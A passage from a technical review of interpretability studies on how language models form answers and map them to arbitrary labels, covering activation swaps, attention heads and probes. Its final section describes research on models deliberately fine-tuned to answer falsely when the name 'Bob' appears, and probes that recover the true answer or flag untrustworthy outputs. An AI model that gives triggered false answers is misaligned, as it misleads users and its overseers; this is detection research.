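Neither prompt yields "cat" without the swap. The labels "cat" and "dog" in the receiving prompt are still available to the remaining layers, because tokens in these models attend only to earlier tokens, so changing the activations at the last token does not affect the demonstrations. Each of the three likely outputs therefore has a different meaning.

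| Output after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "dog" | The copied state held no answer that the later layers could use, so the receiving prompt's own answer survived |
| "cat" | The copied state held an answer, and the later layers expressed it in the receiving prompt's labels |
| "true" | The copied state already held the source's label word |

The two prompts must end with different test pairs. If they ended with the same sentences, the receiving run would answer "cat" without the swap, so a "cat" answer after the swap would not show that the copied state had any effect. Even after a swap, the later layers could attend to the sentences in the receiving prompt and solve the task again. If the model normally answers the receiving pair with "dog", only the copied state can supply the other answer.

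### Flip rates from layer to layer

Tao and colleagues repeated the swap at every layer except the last, where it would simply replace the output word. The *flip rate* is the percentage of cases in which the output changes to the predicted word, here from "dog" to "cat". They counted a rate of at least 70% as adequate support for their hypotheses and 90% or more as very strong support, though these cut-offs are conventions rather than statistical tests.

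In a baseline, both prompts used "true" and "false". A successful swap then changes "false" to "true", whether the copied state holds an abstract answer or the output word itself. The baseline therefore shows how well a swap at each layer can transfer an answer in either form. If the flip rate with "cat" and "dog" is close to the baseline, the state at that layer works about equally well with either set of labels. A gap indicates that the state has become tied to the source prompt's labels.

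The labels included related words ("yes" and "no", "good" and "bad") and unrelated ones ("foo" and "bar", "black" and "white"). In Gemma-7B, swaps in layers 1 to 17 rarely worked, and the model mostly kept its original answer, "dog". In layers 18 to 20, nearly all the label sets reached a flip rate of at least 70%. From layer 21 to layer 27, the output shifted towards the source prompt's answer, "true", even though it isn't one of the labels in the receiving prompt.

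So between about 64% and 71% of the way through the network, the last token's state contains information that later layers can turn into either "true" or "cat", depending on which demonstrations they attend to. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the model's own layers decode the state.

### Film reviews, news topics and larger models

The researchers repeated the experiment on two more entailment datasets, and also on IMDb film reviews and AGNews, a set of news articles on four topics. They also tested three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The table shows the layers where they judged the swaps effective with some of the arbitrary labels.

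| Model and number of layers | Entailment (MultiNLI), "cat" and "dog" | Film reviews, "cat" and "dog" | News topics, "a" to "d" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, 28 | 18–20 | 18–20 | 18–19 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, 32 | 15–19 | 17 | 16–18 |
| Gemma-2-27B, 46 | 24–29 | 24–27 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 80 | 34–52 | 39–52 | 35–47 |

The film-review results are closest to the "A" and "B" experiment of Halawi and colleagues. The source prompts used "positive" and "negative", and swapping in a state from one of them could make the model output the matching animal. With these labels, accuracy without a swap ranged from 70.9% in Gemma-7B to 90.8% in Llama-3.1-70B, so all four models had learned the mapping reasonably well.

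The effective range is much longer in Llama-3.1-70B than in the smaller models, and it begins earlier relative to the model's depth. On entailment, it starts 43% of the way through Llama-3.1-70B and 64% of the way through Gemma-7B. A layer number or percentage from one model is therefore a poor guide to where the answer forms in another.

The results for news topics were less tidy. Flip rates sometimes fell earlier than in the two-class tasks, and the swapped runs produced some words that were not labels in either prompt. These included "science" and "technology" for the topic "sci/tech", and "politics" for articles labeled "world". Tao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the answer survived the swap but verbalization was easier to disrupt with four classes. The near-synonyms also suggest that the copied state represents the topic in a form close to ordinary topic words, rather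 than as a neutral code not yet mapped to a label.

### Changing the task while keeping the labels

A high flip rate could also occur if the copied state contains a summary of the source's sentences but no answer. After the swap, the later layers could classify that summary using the receiving prompt's demonstrations and output "cat".

To examine this, Tao and colleagues kept the labels "true" and "false" in both prompts and varied the task in the source prompt. The task in the receiving prompt was always to judge entailment. The source prompt used the same kind of sentence pairs, but the task was, for example, to decide whether they came from government files or from fiction, or whether the second sentence contained a negation. If the copied state held only the sentences, the later layers would compute entailment, and their output should match the answer to the source task only about half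 the time.

In all but one setting, the match rate rose well above 50% at layers before those where swaps between label sets stopped working. In Gemma-7B, the swaps were again effective at layers 18 to 20. The copied state must therefore reflect the source prompt's task as well as its sentences.

The researchers consider this evidence weaker than the evidence from the changed labels. The curves varied more between tasks. In Llama-3.1-70B, swaps became effective at layer 34 for entailment, but at layer 40 or 41 for the two tasks about the origin of a text. The prompts also needed explicit instructions because the models did poorly without them, and even with instructions, Gemma-7B was only 58–61% accurate on three of the four substitute tasks.

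The control also doesn't show whether the state contains a finished answer. The state could instead contain the sentences and a description of the source's task, which later layers use to work out the answer. The pilot study makes this less likely, since a linear probe could already decode the entailment answer in layers 15 to 20, but the swap alone can't distinguish the two cases.

### How far the result reaches

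The flip rate compares the new output with the source run's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the model wrongly answers "true" in the source run, a swap that produces "cat" still counts as a success. The experiment also didn't permute any of the label sets, so the models had no false demonstrations to imitate. It shows that an answer can transfer from one set of labels to another, but not that a model has a correct answer internally when its output is wrong.

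Researchers could test for that with a variation in which they copy the source state from a prompt with permuted labels into a prompt with correct labels, using a layer before the model selects a word. If the output then expressed the right judgment, the permuted-label run must have contained that judgment even though the model was about to give the wrong label.

The source prompt in each swap always used the default labels, such as "true" and "false", and arbitrary labels appeared only in the receiving prompt. The later layers of a "cat" and "dog" run can evidently use an answer formed in a "true" and "false" run. This suggests that they normally receive something similar from their own earlier layers, and the pilot probes support this, but no swap tested it by taking a state from an arbitrary-label prompt.

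Within each model, the effective range on MultiNLI began at the same layer for every label set, but much of this agreement comes from using a fixed source. A swap can't succeed until the source state contains the answer, and the source used the same labels every time. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that inference always finishes at the same point. Tao and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and note that only some of the layers before a successful swap may take part in inference.

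The researchers selected most of the cases for accuracy, generally requiring more than 70% and adjusting the prompt format and the number of demonstrations to reach it. They reasonably avoided selecting on flip rates. In some cases with accuracy near 60%, the pattern was similar but weaker. The findings therefore describe prompts on which the models do fairly well, and they cover only open models without instruction tuning.

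Each dataset supplied about 300 test examples, and the flip rates are averages over three sets of demonstrations. For a rate of 70% and a sample of 300, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the middle layers from the early ones, but not to determine exactly where a curve crosses the threshold.

### Removing information about other tasks

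Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning* that, without demonstrations, a model represents many possible answers at once. Given "Donald Trump, label:", it may continue with "President" when the user wanted "Male". On this view, demonstrations help by removing the information that belongs to other tasks.

To show that the wanted answer is already there, they inserted a trained filter into one layer of a model that saw no demonstrations:

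$$h' = h\,W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the last token. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ reduces it to a few numbers, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ builds a new state of the original size from them. After the filter, the last token could no longer attend to the rest of the prompt, so the answer had to come from what the state already contained. Without demonstrations, Llama-3.2-1B produced the right label for 4.5% of the film reviews in SST-2, mostly because it answered with words other than the labels. A filter that kept as few as two dimensions greatly improved its accuracy.

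Cho and colleagues then trained the filter to produce "positive" and "negative", froze one half, and retrained the other to produce "A" and "B". Retraining only $W_{\text{dec}}$ gave 84% accuracy, nearly as high as the 88% from retraining both halves. Retraining only $W_{\text{enc}}$ gave 0%. They conclude that $W_{\text{enc}}$ extracts the sentiment and $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines how the model expresses it, in line with the two functions Tao and colleagues proposed.

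The 84% is the more informative figure because it shows that features chosen for producing "positive" and "negative" were also sufficient for producing letters. The 0% is less surprising because a frozen $W_{\text{dec}}$ can write only in the few directions it learned for the old words, so it may be unable to produce a letter. The filter was also trained on 2,048 examples with correct answers, so it can learn a task much as a probe can. The experiment therefore shows that the two steps can be separated in a trained add-on, but it doesn't show that the model separates them when it learns letters from a prompt.

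### Denoising heads and missing labels

The researchers also used the filter to study ordinary prompts with demonstrations. They measured the share of the variation among hidden states that passes through it, which they call covariance flux. In the middle and late layers, this share grew with the number of demonstrations. A written instruction did not have the same effect, even when it named the labels and improved accuracy. The two ways of setting a mapping may therefore prepare the last token's state differently.

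Cho and colleagues then switched off attention heads one at a time. They call a head a *denoising head* if removing it clearly lowers the covariance flux. Few of these heads are also label-copying induction heads. The one they examined in detail attends mainly to the words of the new input.

The difference between copying and denoising is clearest in the *unseen-label condition*, in which the right label for the new input never appears in the demonstrations. For example, a favourable review might follow eight unfavourable ones, all labelled "negative", so copying can't produce "positive". The table shows average accuracy on six classification datasets with eight demonstrations, before and after removing denoising heads or the same number of random heads.

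| Model | Right label in the demonstrations? | All heads | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 80.5% | 75.1% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 21.7% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 76.4% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 23.5% | 11.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Yes | 78.9% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | No | 48.7% | 37.5% | 46.3% |

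Without the denoising heads, Llama-3-8B loses about two thirds of its accuracy when the right label is missing, which leaves it close to its average of 7.7% with no demonstrations. It loses only about five points when the label is present, presumably because it can still copy. The instruction-tuned Qwen model keeps most of its accuracy in both conditions, so these heads can't be the only source of unseen labels. The researchers searched only some of the layers in these models and may have missed some denoising heads.

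A model can supply a missing "positive" because it knows from pretraining what the word means and that it is the opposite of "negative". It could not supply a missing "foo" this way, because if every demonstration has the label "bar", nothing in the prompt suggests that "foo" is an option. With arbitrary labels, denoising may help the model focus on sentiment, but the label has to come from the demonstrations or an instruction. The unseen-label result therefore applies to meaningful words and doesn't show how a model produces an arbitrary label.

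Cho and colleagues also report a limit to their account. A filter improved the model's performance when the task was to match people to professions, but no filter helped when the task was to match countries to capitals. They attribute this difference to the number of possible answers. Classification groups many inputs under a few labels, so a model can discard most of what distinguishes the inputs, but each country has its own capital.

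### Swapping smaller parts of the state

Copying an entire hidden state moves everything in it, so Gao and Gao used finer swaps to find which parts matter when the labels are "foo" and "bar". An attention head compares the current position with a *key* at each earlier position and copies *values* from the positions that match. In Qwen3-4B, exchanging the two labels throughout the prompt reversed the model's preference, and the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of this effect. When the researchers instead changed the class of one demonstration's sentence and kept its label, most of the effect passed through the keys. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length hardly changed the answer.

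Each label token thus stores the label as a value and the class of the preceding sentence as a key. The label-reading heads use these keys to find the labels that fit the new sentence. Gao and Gao tested this step by changing the class of the new sentence and copying over only the outputs of two attention heads, a little over 60% of the way through the network. This produced 40% of the change in the model's preference, while copying random pairs of heads had almost no effect. When they held the later attention heads' queries fixed, the effect of the two heads nearly disappeared.

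This describes the verbalization function concretely as a lookup in the demonstrations. It would also explain why a state from a prompt with the labels "true" and "false" can produce "cat", since the state supplies the class to search for and the receiving prompt supplies the label for that class. However, the models and tasks differ, and the two steps are not equally localized in every model. No pair of heads was as important in SmolLM3-3B, and in Llama-3.2-3B the processing of the new sentence was spread over layers 10 to 27.

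Other studies find similar divisions. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* describes some attention heads that move the hidden state towards the set of possible labels and others that turn it towards the right label within that set. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the causal effects of abstract variables from those of the tokens that stand for them. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reports that models choose the content of a multiple-choice option before its letter.

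*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) claims a similar separation in nine models, but its evidence is less direct. Copying the output of late feed-forward blocks transferred the type of task, such as matching names to sports. To transfer a specific pairing, Kim copied the whole state at the last token from a prompt in which Tim goes with basketball to one in which Tim goes with tennis. The output changed to "basketball" in 62% of cases. In the one model for which Kim names the layer, the swap was at layer 22 of 24, where the state may already contain the word "basketball". The swap could therefore succeed by moving the word without moving a separate answer, like getting "true" and not "cat" in the earlier example.

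Causal tests can also fail. Han and colleagues tried interventions in their study of written reasoning, but these did not pass the researchers' own checks, so they drew no conclusion about whether the models had settled on an answer before stating it.

### A task with the opposite order

Translation shows that models don't always find an answer before they find how to express it. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied the last token's state between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They copied it from a prompt for the Italian word for "book" into a prompt for the Chinese word for "lemon".

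| Layer of the swap | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The language of the output changed before the concept did. If the model had formed the concept first, some layers should have produced "book" in Chinese, which corresponds to "cat" in the entailment example. No layer did so reliably.

The concept was still separable from the language. Dumas and colleagues also copied states at the end of the word to be translated, from a given layer through all later ones, averaging them over several source prompts for the same concept. When the copying began in the first half of the network, the model did produce "book" in Chinese. The concept seems to form at the word itself and reach the last token only after the output language has been set there.

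The order found at the last token may therefore depend on where in the prompt the model does each step. It also varies with the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that parallel research on factual recall in several languages found the opposite order. For film reviews with letter labels, a swap at the final colon could miss a judgment the model has already formed at the end of the review.

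## Multiple-choice questions with changed answer letters

Multiple-choice prompts list the candidate answers one by one before asking for a letter, so researchers can look for a judgment well before the final colon. A typical question states that an object is white, asks what colour it is, and offers "(A) white", "(B) grey", "(C) black" and "(D) brown". The letters are as arbitrary as those in SST-2-A/B, where the model has to infer from the demonstrations a single mapping that holds for every film review in the prompt. A multiple-choice prompt instead prints each letter beside the answer it stands for, and the pairing changes with every question.

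A multiple-choice prompt lists each option with its letter, so the model doesn't have to learn what "A" means, but it does have to find the right letter for each question. Researchers call the ability to connect an option's text with its letter *symbol binding*. A model could also use the order of the list and pick "C" because the third option is right, which isn't possible in a film-review prompt. Multiple-choice experiments can therefore show how a model turns a judgment into a letter, but they provide no evidence about how models infer a mapping from demonstrations.

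### Heads that copy the right letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied this step in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models. They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions on subjects from school biology to accounting. The table gives the models' accuracy when scored by the answer letter they chose and when scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer texts. Random guessing would score 25%.

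| Chinchilla size | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model has some relevant knowledge but can't use it to choose the correct answer letter. To isolate this failure, the researchers also asked the models which of four options matched a given word fragment, a task that requires no knowledge. The two smaller models limited their answers to the letters "A" to "D" but spread their probability evenly over them instead of favouring the correct one.

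In the largest model, a group of attention heads that Lieberum and colleagues call *correct letter heads* attend from the last token to the right letter and copy it to the output. Other heads, the *content gatherers*, attend to the text of the right option and bring information about it to the last token, where it determines what the correct letter heads search for. The researchers guessed that the correct letter heads search by an option's place in the list, such as third, rather than by its text. Each letter comes before its option, so the hidden state at "(C)" can't contain the words that follow it.

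They tested this guess by changing the letters. First they used ordinary questions to compress the information each head uses for matching to three numbers. The compressed version transferred an answer from one prompt to another as well as the full version did. When random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced the usual letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to half of the loss, a measure based on the log-probability of the right letter. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly even without intervention, and the heads barely attended to the digits. So the heads seem to use a mixture of "nth item in a list" and something specific to A, B, C and D.

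However, swapping in individual components from a prompt where "B" was correct usually lowered the score of "B", and the researchers could not explain why.

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) describes similar "copy" heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also processes images. With every set of option labels, the same four heads ranked among the ten that focused most sharply on a single label, but how sharply they focused varied between sets. Changing the letters can therefore make these heads work less well even when the model still uses the same ones.

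### Letters that the prompt never offered

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, traced the answer letters through the layers of three open models: Olmo 0724 7B Instruct (32 layers), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32) and Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28). They used MMLU, HellaSwag (which tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a text) and their own colour-copying task. A question in the colour task might say that corn is yellow and then ask what colour corn is. The models always gave the right colour when they could answer with the word itself, so a wrong letter on this task is a failure of symbol binding, the matching of an answer to its letter.

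Each question came in twelve versions, with the right option in each of the four positions and the options labelled A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X or 1/2/3/4. Many models were almost perfect on the colour task but far from perfect on the other two datasets, which suggests that they could handle the labels but that the questions themselves were hard for them. Olmo's base model acquired the skill abruptly in training, with its accuracy on the colour task rising from near chance after 80,000 steps to nearly 100% after 100,000.

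Wiegreffe and colleagues read each layer with the logit lens, which they call vocabulary projection, and also swapped activations between two versions of the same question. The right option came first in one version and second in the other, and they copied the last token's hidden state between them. In Olmo, copying the state at layer 24 was enough to change "A" to "B", and a single attention head caused most of this effect. With the logit lens, the right letter made its largest gains at layers 26 and 29, so the state determined the answer at least two layers before the letter became clearly readable. They therefore treat negative logit-lens results in early layers as uninformative.

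When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though the prompt's three worked examples also used the unusual letters. The letters from the prompt took over abruptly at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. A second random set, O/E/B/P, gave the same pattern, but with the digits 1 to 4, the probabilities of A to D stayed negligible.

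This makes a reading from an intermediate layer hard to interpret. Suppose the second option is right and labeled "Z", and a researcher reads Olmo at layer 27. If the researcher compares only Q, Z, R and X, the model may seem not to have chosen yet. If they take the highest-scoring token and it is "B", they will count the answer as wrong, even though "B" is the usual label of the second option. The model may have picked the right option in either case.

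In film-review prompts that use "A" and "B" as labels, an early "A" may have little to do with the mapping in the prompt, because models predict these letters by default. Calibrated accuracy corrects for this, unlike the raw top token.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) that the possible answers usually become visible before the choice among them. They applied the tuned lens to four models, with four worked examples in each prompt. The valid labels rose to the top ranks within the first half of the layers. After that, the leading letter in Pythia-6.9B kept changing on MMLU, with some preference for "A" in the middle layers. On film reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

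Gupta and colleagues found support for this division by copying the last token's state from a film-review prompt into an MMLU prompt. When they copied it at early layers, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but at later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". A letter that appears at an early layer may therefore show only that the model has identified what kind of reply is due. The study used standard letters, so its results don't show whether the model took them from the prompt or would have expected them anyway. Olmo's early preference for A to D shows that the letters a model expects can differ from those in the prompt.

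### The place of an option and its letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that Olmo determines the position of the correct option at layer 24 and the label printed there at layer 29. They swapped hidden states between two versions of a question, one labeled A to D and the other labeled with digits, with the correct option in the same position in both. The swap changed the label the model gave only at layer 29 and later. This result fits what Tao and colleagues found when they moved answers between label sets, but Wiegreffe and colleagues offer their two-step account only as one possible explanation.

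*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of locating computations inside models, tests the same idea more directly. The researchers copy selected features of a hidden state from the model's run on a source prompt into its run on a receiving prompt. Suppose the receiving prompt labels its options A to D and the second is right, while the source prompt labels its options Q, Z, R and X and the fourth is right. If the copied features represent the position of the right option, the model should output "D", the label of the fourth option in the receiving prompt. If they represent the label itself, it should output "X". As with "cat" in the entailment experiment, the model would not output "D" for either prompt without the copied features.

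On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, copying the features for the place in the best layer produced the predicted output in 88% of cases in Gemma-2 2B and 84% in Llama-3.1 8B. Copying the features for the label did so in 94% and 99% of cases. The method learns which features to copy by training on the hypothesis's predictions, so it is likely to find the most favourable features available. Copying the whole state also worked in some layers but did poorly on average, because it moves the place and the label together.

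A model could retrieve an option's letter by its place or in other ways. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways a model can look up an item that is grouped with others in a prompt. It can use the group's position, another member of the group, or a pointer to the item itself. For the colour question, the model would find the letter of the first option, find the letter that goes with "white", or point directly to "A". *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes "select-and-copy" heads that choose an option's label by the meaning of its text rather than its place. A mixture of these methods might explain why Chinchilla's heads worked only partly with random letters.

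### Reading the winner before the answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues swapped states only at the last token, so they could have missed a choice that the model made earlier in the prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* therefore compares the line break after the final option, where the model has read every candidate but not yet the word "Answer", with the answer prefix, which consists of "Answer", a colon and an opening bracket. The paper tests Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers) on 2,365 ARC-Easy items and 100 colour questions about "this object", which has no usual colour that the models could remember.

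A probe was first trained at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. The probe trained on ARC-Easy also worked on the colour questions without further training. It ranked the right option first in every question in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen3. So the models seem to represent each option as right or wrong while still processing the list.

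Another probe, with four possible outputs, could identify the overall winner from the middle layers at the end of the options. In the answer prefix, its accuracy was low until the later layers, where it rose sharply.

On an ordinary prompt, the probe's output doesn't show whether it detects an option's position or its letter, because the second option is always "B". The researchers therefore reassigned the letters at random, kept the options in the same order, and applied the probe without retraining it. If the letters in the colour question become C, A, D, B, "white" is still first but its letter is "C". A probe that detects position will still output "A" for "white", while one that detects letters will output "C".

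| Where the probe reads | Scored against the winner's place | Scored against the winner's new letter |
|---|---|---|
| End of the options | High in the middle layers | Collapses at every layer |
| Answer prefix | Collapses near the output | Rises late, close to 100% |

The researchers conclude that the models first choose an answer by its content and only later connect it with a letter. "Content" has a narrow meaning here, because the probe detects the position of the chosen answer's text in the list. With only four outputs, it can't represent a text such as "white", since the texts differ from question to question.

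The probe's collapse at the end of the options also doesn't prove that the letter is absent there. In training, place and letter always went together, so the probe could succeed by learning only one of them. A new probe trained on prompts with reassigned letters would be a fairer test. Training on both letter mappings similarly helped Jang and colleagues' readout.

### Swapping the states that the probes read

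To find out whether the models use this information, the researchers made pairs of prompts with different right letters. In some pairs, two options exchanged letters, and in others they exchanged texts. The researchers then copied states from the original prompt into the changed one and measured how far the original answer returned:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{swapped}} - \ell_{\text{changed}}}{\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{changed}}}.$$

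Here $\ell$ is the logit of the letter that was correct in the original prompt. A value of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the logit.

When they copied only the part of the state that the four-way probe uses, faithfulness was negligible at the end of the options and at the word "Answer". It increased at the colon and exceeded 1 at the opening bracket, just before the letter. These swaps support the late stage much better than the early one. The winner is readable at the end of the options, but the models don't seem to use that signal to choose the answer.

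The researchers also swapped states between the two prompts at the line breaks after the two affected options. They swapped either the whole state or only its component along the direction used by the right-or-wrong probe. They matched the options either by letter or by text. Matching by text put the state after "white" in one prompt at the position after "white" in the other.

| Exchanged between options | Options matched by | Llama, one direction | Llama, whole state | Qwen3, one direction | Qwen3, whole state |
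|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters | Letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Texts | Text | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Texts | Letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Changing the single direction works only when the options are matched by letter. The researchers take this as a sign that the signal is tied to the letter, but a simpler signal that means only "this option is right" would produce the same pattern. "White" is the right option in both prompts, so copying the signal from "white" to "white" changes almost nothing. Matching by letter copies the signal onto "grey", which has the letter "A" in the changed prompt, and the model moves towards "A".

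On this explanation, the result is good causal evidence that the models judge the options early. Changing one number after each of two options shifts the answer strongly in Llama and moderately in Qwen3. The models may not need to store their choice at the end of the list, because they can still use the marks left at each option when they process the answer prefix.

The first row of the table complicates the idea that letters come late. When the options swap letters and the researchers match them by text, the two states share the option's text, position and correctness, and differ mainly in the letter. Yet copying the whole state restores the original letter completely in Llama and mostly in Qwen3. The state after an option therefore seems to include that option's letter, in a form that later layers use. If so, the models bind each letter to its text as they read the list, and the late step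 retrieves the chosen option's letter. This is an inference from the reported scores, but the study itself places the binding close to the answer.

### Answers without letters

Open questions show how an answer forms when there is no letter to retrieve. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models 2,256 factual questions with 62 recurring answers, such as a person's country of citizenship. At each layer, Rana averaged the last token's states over all the questions to which a model gave the same answer to get that answer's *centroid*. A new question counted as readable if its state was closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give.

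In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of readable questions jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 and later reached 94%. The other models showed a similar jump between 62% and 71% of the way through the network. The centroid of a country was nearly the same whether the question concerned a person, a town or a film. Removing the output directions of all the answer words did not change readability in Llama-3.1-8B, so the centroids contain more than the word that the logit lens would read. They could still represent a plan to produce that word, and Rana notes that the tests can't distinguish a plan from a more abstract answer.

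Rana also took the states of wrongly answered questions and shifted them from the centroid of the given answer to the centroid of the right answer. At 90% of the models' depth, this corrected 83–97% of the answers, compared with 2–4% for random shifts of the same size. Shifts made before the jump corrected at most 1%. The models therefore use the region where a state settles to produce their answers. But states settle around the answer that the model gives, whether it is right or wrong, so convergence alone doesn't indicate that a correct answer is hidden behind a false one.

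Adding options brought out knowledge that the open questions had missed. A wrong open answer was a "near miss" if the model picked the right option in at least three of four option orders when Rana asked the same question as multiple choice. In the three larger models, 52–60% of the wrong open answers were near misses. For these questions, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest at the layer of the jump, while for other wrong answers its median rank was between 4 and 8. In Llama-3.2-1B, only 6% of the wrong answers were near misses. A small model may be bad at the multiple-choice format, as the smaller Chinchilla models were, but Rana didn't test this.

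Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters seem to lose little accuracy on ordinary knowledge questions from having to retrieve the answer's letter. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to identify the right option from the last token's state and compared their accuracy with the models' own. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science benchmark, the probe was no more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.2 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it was more accurate by 21.3 and 19.6 points, respectively. If these models often identified the right option but failed to retrieve its letter, we would expect a gap on both benchmarks, so the gap on TruthfulQA probably has another cause.

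### Where the models differ

In these studies, a few attention heads are mainly responsible for turning a chosen option into a label. In Olmo, the feed-forward blocks raised the scores of all the options together, and attention produced the differences between those scores. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found heads in the middle layers of Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 models that copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama-3, the options form four separate clusters before the main head copies one option, much as Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla.

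The models differ more in how closely they tie a place in the list to a particular letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* found that reassigning the letters substantially changed the arrangement of the hidden states at those letters in Qwen3-8B, while in Llama-3.2-3B the arrangement depended more on the order of the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw the early preference for A to D in a Qwen model but did not report it for Llama. The two studies used different versions of each family, but together they suggest that Qwen models link "second option" with "B" more tightly than Llama models do. If so, an early reading with unusual letters would be more misleading for Qwen.

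Chinchilla failed when the answer labels were digits, whereas Olmo used digits without first favouring A to D. Size does not determine whether a model can do the letter step at all. A Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters performed at chance, while a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion did well. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the step is easy to learn but that multiple-choice questions were rare in Chinchilla's training data.

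Much of this evidence comes from questions that the models answered correctly. Wiegreffe and colleagues required correct answers to both versions before they swapped states, and Mueller and colleagues discarded every pair with a mistake in it. Their results describe how a model turns a correct choice into the correct letter. A wrong letter could arise when the model chooses an answer, when it converts that choice to a letter, or from something else in the prompt.

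## Wrong answers that have other causes

Whether "A" is the right label for a film review depends on the mapping used for scoring, but 37 + 15 = 52 is true whatever the prompt contains. If a model rejects the sum, it is wrong, and we can test whether its hidden states still represent the sum as true. Such a test also needs a known reason for the false output. Training may have rewarded a false answer, the prompt may push the model towards one, or the model may fail to recall a fact it has learned. Arbitrary labels provide neither a truth independent of the scoring nor a reason for the model to give a false answer, so results from them may not extend to these cases.

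### Models trained to answer falsely for "Bob"

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained models to make errors. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 two-answer datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each was trained to give the correct answer when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, and the answer given by a false but fairly plausible rule when "Bob" appeared. For addition, the rule counts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high. For reviews, it labels a text positive if the text contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

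The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. They then applied the probes unchanged to Bob's prompts, where the two answers differ.

In the middle layers, the probes' predictions usually still matched the correct answer when the model was about to give Bob's false one. In later layers, they sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore propose using the earliest layer where a probe performs nearly as well on Alice's prompts as it does at the best layer, meaning that its AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. This rule needs no examples of the model's errors, which is useful because in practice nobody may know where the errors are.

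They score each probe by the share of a gap that it recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's false labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the true labels in Alice's prompts. The best method, a logistic probe that uses two copies of the prompt, each with a different possible answer added, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained this probe only on Alice's easiest questions and applied it to Bob's hardest ones. It still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, recovered 54%.

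A high score on addition is not very surprising, because Bob's rule seems to require working out the true sum first. The rule for reviews doesn't require judging the review, yet the best method recovered 92% of the gap on that task. On science questions, where Bob accepts any answer that appears in the accompanying passage, it recovered only 40%.

These models are still a favourable case because they were also trained to answer the same kinds of question correctly, which favoured continuing to compute the truth. A model trained only on the false rule might not compute it. Mallen and colleagues also found that probes with random weights quite often separated the classes reasonably well once the sign of each probe had been chosen using Alice's easy questions, so one successful transfer is weaker evidence than it seems.

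The researchers also tried to flag an untrustworthy answer without having to identify the right one. They combined the probe scores from all the layers and measured how unusual the combination was compared with Alice's easy questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95.

### Predictions under prompt injection

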